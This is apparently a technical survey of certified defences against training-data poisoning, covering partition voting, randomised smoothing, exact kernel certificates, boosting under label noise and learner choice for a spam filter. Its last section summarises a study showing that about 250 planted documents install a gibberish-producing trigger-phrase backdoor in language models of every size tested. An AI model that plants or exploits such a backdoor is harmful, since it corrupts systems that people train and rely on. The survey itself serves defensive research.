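The theorems about voting need a concept class of known VC dimension, but a learner can certify individual predictions without one. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) used a hash function to assign each training image to a group by its own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or removing one image doesn't move the others. They trained one network per group and combined the networks' predictions by voting.

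Each insertion or deletion affects one group, so it can change at most one vote. As with voting over feature groups, r such changes cannot alter the prediction if r ≤ ⌊g/2⌋, where g is the winner's lead, adjusted for ties. With 50 groups and a vote of 34 to 16, the lead is 18, so the prediction is safe against up to nine changes.

The prediction can withstand only four replacements. Each replacement can change two votes, because the new example may land in a different group from the one it replaces. If the adversary can change only labels, the learner can assign groups by features alone. Each flip then affects one group, so the prediction can withstand nine flips.

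If the learner receives contaminated data that differ from the clean data by at most nine insertions and deletions, the vote of 34 to 16 gives the same answer as the clean data would have. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers attackers who plant a pattern in the training data and later add it to the test input, unless the pattern would fool the classifier even without planted training data.

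The next table shows how many changes to the training data at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly. The brackets give the approximate share of the training data that this represents. Randomised smoothing is a competing defence against label flips.

| Dataset | Label flips, smoothing | Label flips, voting | Insertions or deletions, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
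| MNIST | under 200 (0.3%) | over 600 (1%) | over 500 (0.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 175 (0.35%) | over 300 (0.6%) | 9 (0.02%) |
| German traffic signs | – | 176 (0.4%) | 20 (0.05%) |

To withstand 500 insertions, a prediction needs a lead of 1,000 votes and therefore at least 1,000 groups. Each MNIST network then gets at most 60 images on average, which is enough for simple digits but far too few for photographs. The guarantees for label flips are larger because Levine and Feizi assumed that the images were trustworthy. Every network could therefore learn visual features from all the images and needed its own group only for the labels.

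*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the greatest achievable robustness, provided that the classifiers in each group learn from as few examples as possible. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting from separate images to networks of linked items, where an adversary may change labels or links. The method assigns each link to a group by the features of the two items the link connects, so changing one link still affects only one group.

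### Hiding label flips in random noise

Randomised smoothing, which Elan Rosenfeld and others applied to training labels in 2020, uses random flips to mask deliberate ones. In principle, the learner makes many copies of the training data, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a classifier on every copy and takes the majority answer. Suppose there are two classes and a share p of the classifiers give the winning answer. Then r deliberate flips can't change the result if

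r·(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q) < −½·ln(4p(1 − p)).

The left side is the relative entropy between the noisy labels with and without the deliberate flips, which measures how easy it is to tell them apart. The right side is the smallest relative entropy that could bring p down to one half. If p is 99 per cent, the prediction can withstand 4 deliberate flips at q = 0.3 and 80 at q = 0.45. More noise makes deliberate flips harder to detect, but it also makes a share of 99 per cent harder to reach.

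Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the outcome without training on many noisy copies. Levine and Feizi report that these classifiers had an accuracy below 60 per cent on clean MNIST images, compared with over 93 per cent for voting.

### Exact certificates for wide networks

Both voting and smoothing can underestimate how many changes a prediction withstands. Voting, for example, assumes that a single bad example could reverse any vote. A tighter guarantee requires knowing how changes in the training data affect the classifier, which is hard to work out for an ordinary neural network. An infinitely wide network is easier to analyse, because with a suitable loss it behaves like a support vector machine whose kernel, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's design.

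*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses this equivalence for adversaries who perturb features. It combines the adversary's choice of data and the conditions for optimal training in one mixed-integer linear programme. The resulting certificates are valid but incomplete, so they can fail to certify predictions that are safe. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives exact certificates for label flips, but solving its programme is NP-hard and practical only for a few hundred examples.

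In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle for strongly regularised machines. If the cap on each example's weight is low enough, every example reaches it, whatever the labels. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for an input x is then the sign of

Σ yᵢQ(x, xᵢ),

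where Q is the kernel. This is a form of the averaging learner from the previous section. Each flip reverses the sign of one term, so the adversary's best strategy is to flip the terms that contribute most to the current answer. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1, their sum is 13. Flipping the first reduces it to 3 and flipping the second as well reduces it to −5, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip. The main computing cost is sorting the terms.

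Without splitting the data, this method certified some correct CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, 2 per cent of the training set. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, no certificate for CIFAR-10 exceeded 500.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined such calculations with voting. Suppose 11 groups vote 7 to 4. The usual bound guarantees the result against only one flip. If every group on the winning side would need 20 flips to change its vote, however, the adversary must change two of them, so the result withstands 39 flips. With this extra information, fewer and larger groups can give better guarantees, as these medians over correctly classified images show for networks trained with a regression loss:

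| Dataset | Few groups | Many groups |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 groups) | 173 flips (1,000 groups) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 groups) | 82 flips (1,200 groups) |

The smaller ensembles also need about a hundredth as many trained classifiers. The advantage depends on strong regularisation, and more groups helped when regularisation was very weak. These medians aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results, which used other classifiers and counted all test images.

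The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The difference in output between a network of finite width w and an infinitely wide one shrinks roughly like ln(w)/√w, so a certificate that holds by only a small margin may not carry over to the finite network. The CIFAR-10 classifier was also quite simple, with one hidden layer without a nonlinear activation, and it used features that another network had learned from unlabelled images. The adversary in this threat model can't alter those images.

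### How certificates compare with attacks

The number of changes that a certificate guarantees to be safe can be much smaller than the number used in a successful attack. Voting protected half of the MNIST images against flips of about 1 per cent of the labels, even with the worst set of flips chosen for each image separately. This result is not directly comparable with the experiment described earlier, in which a single set of flips, affecting 20 per cent of the labels, lowered the average accuracy of logistic regression by only 7 percentage points.

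Part of the gap is due to loose certificates or to splitting the data. For the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify correct answers for nearly 80 per cent of test images with a single model, at a number of label flips where their best ensemble could certify none. Other classifiers really are fragile. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* cites an attack in which one flipped label reduced a graph network's accuracy by over 17 per cent on a small dataset of linked scientific papers.

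Certificates for single predictions also overstate the total damage if the adversary must use the same contaminated data against all test inputs. Suppose three groups vote on three messages, and each vote is two to one, with a different group dissenting each time. One inserted example could overturn any one of the three results, so none has a certificate. But an insertion into one group can't overturn the result in which that group dissented, so at least one prediction survives any single insertion. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates such collective certificates for voting and applies them to generated text, treating the choice of each word or word fragment as a separate classification.

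## How should the expected contamination decide the choice of learning algorithm?

The learning algorithm should suit the weakest scenario that covers everything an adversary could plausibly do. For a spam filter with a contamination rate of 2 per cent, ERM is the best choice if users mislabel messages at random, but if a spammer injects messages, a randomised hypothesis can halve ERM's guaranteed error. Preparing for a stronger adversary than the real one can increase the error.

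### A procedure in six steps

1. Establish who can change the training data, whether they control features, labels or both, and whether they can choose the examples.
2. Choose the weakest scenario that covers these powers.
3. Estimate how many examples they could contaminate.
4. Look up the lowest error that any learner can guarantee in this scenario. If it is too high, change how the data are collected, because no other learner will help.
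5. Choose a learner that comes close to this limit in the available computing time.
6. Work out what the learner still guarantees if the scenario is wrong.

Suppose a provider trains a filter on 20,000 messages, of which 400 (2 per cent) are contaminated. The concept class has 1,000 rules, including the true one.

### Mislabelled reports

In the first case, the labels come from users who report messages as spam or legitimate. Users can't alter the messages, so only the labels can be corrupted, and the contamination scenario depends on who chooses the mislabeled messages.

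If users make random slips, or if dishonest users label only messages that the provider assigns to them at random, ERM's error approaches zero as the data grow. With 20,000 messages and a failure probability of 5 per cent, Angluin and Laird's formula guarantees an error below 3.4 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent if no labels were wrong. Collecting more reports would therefore help much more than switching to a robust learner.

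If dishonest users can choose what to report, they can all target the same newsletter. If it accounts for 799 of the 20,000 messages, the 400 false reports outnumber the 399 true ones. If the class also contains a rule that differs from the true one only on this newsletter, ERM will block the newsletter, giving an error of 4 per cent. No deterministic classifier can guarantee less, while a randomised one can guarantee about 2 per cent. If the provider changes step 1 so that it asks users about randomly chosen messages and ignores unsolicited reports, the limit returns to zero.

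### Injected messages

In the second case, a spammer sends 400 of the 20,000 messages and labels them from accounts they control. The spammer can write whole examples but can't delete honest mail, so malicious noise covers the attack and nasty noise would be too pessimistic. ERM's rule makes at most 400 mistakes on the 19,600 honest messages, an error of at most 2.04 per cent. The randomised vote of seven rules halves this bound to 1.02 per cent.

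Both learners are practical with 1,000 rules, but a filter that gives every word its own weight is a halfspace, for which ERM is usually too slow. The provider then needs a faster method that limits each message's influence. Gaïffas and Merad (2022), in *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent*, adjust one weight at a time, using a robust average of the messages' contributions. This takes about as much computing as ordinary training, but its guarantee is for average loss rather than the number of mistakes. Certificates from voting would be impractical here, because withstanding 400 insertions takes at least 800 groups, leaving only 25 messages in each.

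An even weaker scenario applies if every injected message gets the label "spam", as in the attack on SpamBayes. All the "legit" labels are then correct. The learner can reject every rule that contradicts one of them and choose the remaining rule with the fewest mistakes. With enough data, this filter blocks almost no legitimate mail, whatever the spammer sends, and nearly all its mistakes are missed spam. But if a user marks even one spam message as legitimate, the learner will reject the true rule.

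### What if the scenario is wrong?

The next table compares three learners at η = 2 per cent. The "label-noise learner" is the randomised learner that is optimal when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Each figure is the error that the learner's requirement guarantees with unlimited data.

| Learner | Labels flipped at random | Labels flipped by choice | Messages injected | Messages replaced by choice |
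|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 4% | 2.04% | 4% |
| Vote of seven rules | 1.02% | 3% | 1.02% | 3% |
| Label-noise learner | 2% | 2% | 2.04% | 4% |

Each learner is the best of the three in at least one column. The label-noise learner does worse than ERM under random flips because it may imitate the noise. A hypothesis that is wrong on a random 2 per cent of messages disagrees with every rule exactly as often as the noisy labels do. It therefore meets the learner's requirement, and the learner may return it, whereas ERM would find the true rule.

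A provider who can't decide between the scenarios could use the vote of seven rules, which is never the worst of the three. In the last three columns it also guarantees a lower error than any deterministic classifier can. If the provider has trustworthy unlabelled mail, a different learner can reduce the error in the last column to 2 per cent.

### Why no learner is best in every scenario

The proof in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that no single learner is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise needs only one ambiguous kind of message, v. Suppose 18,800 of the 20,000 messages have consistent labels and the other 1,200 are copies of v, 800 labelled "spam" and 400 "legit". These data have two explanations:

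- v is spam, and a spammer injected the 400 copies labelled "legit". The malicious noise rate is 2 per cent and v makes up 4.08 per cent of clean mail. To stay within the limit of 1.02 per cent, the classifier must mark v as spam at least 75 per cent of the time.
- v is legitimate, and users deliberately mislabelled 800 of its 1,200 copies. The label noise rate is 4 per cent and v makes up 6 per cent of clean mail. To stay within the limit of 4 per cent, the classifier must mark v as spam at most 66.7 per cent of the time.

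No answer meets both conditions. More data can't help, because the proportions would stay the same. But the two explanations involve different contamination rates, so the proof applies only to learners that aren't given η.

A developer can still train one predictor and adapt its answers to the expected scenario. Optimal error under agnostic noise is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness that requires a predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with every rule in the class. Suppose the predictor is also calibrated, so that two thirds of the messages it rates 66.7 per cent likely to be spam are labelled spam. The filter can use this probability directly if labels are deliberately flipped, but must raise it to at least 75 per cent if messages are injected. This approach needs more data and more calls to ERM than the specialised learners.

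### Boosting and random label flips

ERM tolerates random label flips, but this guarantee may not hold for the many practical learners that minimise a convex penalty instead of the number of mistakes. Boosting, the best-known example, builds a weighted vote of simple rules. In each round, it adjusts the weight that reduces the total penalty fastest. AdaBoost gives an example with label y and score F the penalty e^(−yF), which grows exponentially with the confidence of a mistake.

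Experimenters noticed in the 1990s that AdaBoost often did badly on noisy data. In 2000, Thomas Dietterich compared ensemble methods and found that bagging, which combines trees trained on random resamples of the data, handled wrong labels much better than AdaBoost.

Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that switching to another convex penalty doesn't solve the problem. For every such penalty and every flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a dataset that the booster can learn perfectly from clean labels but on which random flips make it misclassify half the examples. Neither stopping early nor setting a fixed limit on the weights prevents this.

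Their dataset has four examples, all spam, and two features. The rule "spam if the first feature is positive" is always right. For one choice of feature values, the table shows the scores that minimise AdaBoost's penalty when 10 per cent of labels flip.

| Example | First feature | Second feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Puller | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

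With 10 per cent flips, the average penalty for a score F is 0.9e^(−F) + 0.1e^F, which is lowest at about 1.1. The large-margin example keeps the first weight near 1.1, because a much higher weight would increase the penalty on its flipped copies by more than it reduced the penalty on its correctly labelled ones. If the second weight were zero, the other three examples would have scores of only about 0.055. Increasing the second weight raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's, so the booster increases it. The penalty is lowest at weights of 1.27 and 2.01, which give both penalisers negative scores, so the booster classifies them as legitimate.

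Long and Servedio also tested a version with 21 yes/no features on 100 datasets of 4,000 examples. A majority vote of the features always gave the true label. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, AdaBoost had an average training error of 33 per cent. LogitBoost and MadaBoost, two boosters with gentler penalties, averaged 30 per cent and 27 per cent respectively.

This is weak evidence against the boosted trees that most people use today. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) showed in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the failure depends on the linear model. On the same four examples, a booster with the same kind of penalty finds the right answer if it builds a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. A tree can predict separately in each leaf, where the majority label stays correct at flip rates below one half, while a linear vote has to fit all the examples with the same two weights.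 Their analysis covers only performance on the training data. Long and Servedio note that convex boosters with rich enough base rules can approach the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows.

Some boosters avoid the problem even with simple base rules. Boosters that arrange the rules in a branching program provably tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex penalty.

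### How learners compare in experiments

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer tested three learners under two kinds of contamination, using 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST. In one experiment they gave random images a random wrong label. In the other they planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to some images and labelling them "0". The backdoor succeeds when the model classifies other digits with the square as "0".

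| Learner | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, 20% of labels flipped | Accuracy, 5% backdoor images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 100% |

The random forest was the best choice against flipped labels but gave no protection against the backdoor. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, followed the same pattern. The experiments used only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

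Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, reached the opposite conclusion about random forests. They trained ten learners to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families and flipped between 10 and 100 per cent of the labels at random. The random forest was the least robust, and its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60 per cent of the labels were flipped. The accuracy of a support vector machine hardly changed until more than 60 per cent of the labels were wrong, and a simple neural network did slightly better.

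Such resistance is possible because there are seven families. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six, the right label remains the most common one within a family until about 86 per cent of the labels are wrong. The ranking is less certain, because the paper describes the flipped labels as training labels in most places but as test labels in one. Standard gradient boosting was also robust while XGBoost, which is based on similar ideas, was not, so the general type of learner is not enough to predict performance on a particular dataset.

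For tables of data, recent comparisons favour pretrained models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, with ten random seeds each, on clean data and under eight manipulations. TabPFN had the higher average score in all nine conditions, though in one of them the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Part of the results were:

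| Condition | TabPFN | XGBoost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.026 |
| "Hub poison" | 0.828 | 0.782 | 0.046 |
| "Boundary poison" | 0.843 | 0.819 | 0.024 |
| "Rank" transformation | 0.756 | 0.737 | 0.020 |

The choice between the two learners wouldn't have depended on the scenario here. But TabPFN's lead was smaller than on clean data in five of the eight manipulations, so much of that lead reflects better general accuracy rather than greater robustness.

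Two other studies tested random label errors. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that in simulations with up to 30 per cent label noise, its model came close to the best possible classifier once it had at least 5,000 training examples, and that nearest neighbours was less robust in most settings. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its model tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods when up to half of the labels in six two-class datasets were replaced with random ones. When the classes are balanced, a random label is right half the time, so replacing half of the labels flips about 25 per cent of them. These results don't show how the models would perform if an adversary chose the labels.

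### What the theory leaves to judgement

The contamination rate is usually unknown, but under random flips the learner can estimate it from the lowest training error of any rule in the class. With 20,000 messages and 1,000 rules, this estimate is very likely to be within 1.6 percentage points of η. The method that Diochnos describes is cruder because it only looks for an upper limit. Its first test needs about 360 messages. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the method would almost certainly stop at that test, with a limit of 25 per cent. This limit is good enough for choosing a sample size but far too loose for predicting an error of 2η.

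Neither estimate is safe against an adversary. In the toy filter, flipping the labels of messages 6 and 7 left ERM with no training mistakes, although 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Checking a random sample by hand is safer. If 10 of 500 sampled reports are wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for η runs from about 1 to 3.7 per cent. A cautious provider would plan for the upper end, where deliberate flips can force an error of about 7 per cent on any deterministic classifier.

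Checking labels by hand won't reveal injected messages that are correctly labelled, so for those the provider has to estimate how much mail an attacker could send. Gaïffas and Merad cite a rule of thumb that typical datasets contain between 1 and 10 per cent outliers, but this range describes ordinary data problems and is little guide to a determined attack.

Contaminated validation data can also lead a provider to choose the wrong learner. Suppose the provider compares two filters on 2,000 held-out messages and an adversary can flip 40 of the message labels. Each flip can change the difference between the filters' mistake counts by two, so the adversary can reverse any lead of less than 80 mistakes, or 4 percentage points. Many published comparisons avoid this problem by assuming clean validation data. Sabella and colleagues, for example, corrupted only the training data in their experiments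 on unreliable columns and used clean validation data to decide when to stop training.

Robust methods can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack, as adversarial training and feature voting did in the experiments described earlier. Bhargava and Stamp suggest accepting slightly lower accuracy where attacks are likely. On their clean data, the support vector machine was about 96 per cent accurate and the random forest about 98 per cent.

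Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on the chance of an attack. Suppose an ordinary filter has an error of 2 per cent normally and 20 per cent under attack, while a robust one has 4 per cent in both cases. The robust filter has the lower expected error if the chance of an attack exceeds one in nine. The choice of filter may also affect that chance, because spammers have more reason to attack a vulnerable filter.

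### Should the budget be a fraction or a number?

The limits of η and 2η assume that the adversary controls a fraction of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a fraction can be the wrong unit for backdoors in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

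This doesn't contradict the error limits, which apply to inputs from the clean distribution. The trigger phrase almost never occurs there, so a model can respond to it as the attacker wants while its clean error hardly changes. One plausible explanation for the near-constant number is that extra clean text contains no examples that contradict the planted ones. It is not yet known whether the same holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. Khan and Abusaqer's experiment can't show how few examples a backdoor needs, because their smallest attack used 400 images and nearly always succeeded.

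The unit also determines whether collecting more data helps. Suppose the spam filter's training set grows from 20,000 to 2 million messages. If the spammer can still inject only 400, η falls to 0.02 per cent, and each of the 800 groups in a voting defence holds 2,500 messages instead of 25. If the spammer can still inject 2 per cent, which is now 40,000 messages, the error limits stay the same, and the defence needs at least 80,000 groups, again with 25 messages each. A fraction suits dishonest annotators who do a fixed share of the work, and a number suits an attacker who can edit only a few web pages.
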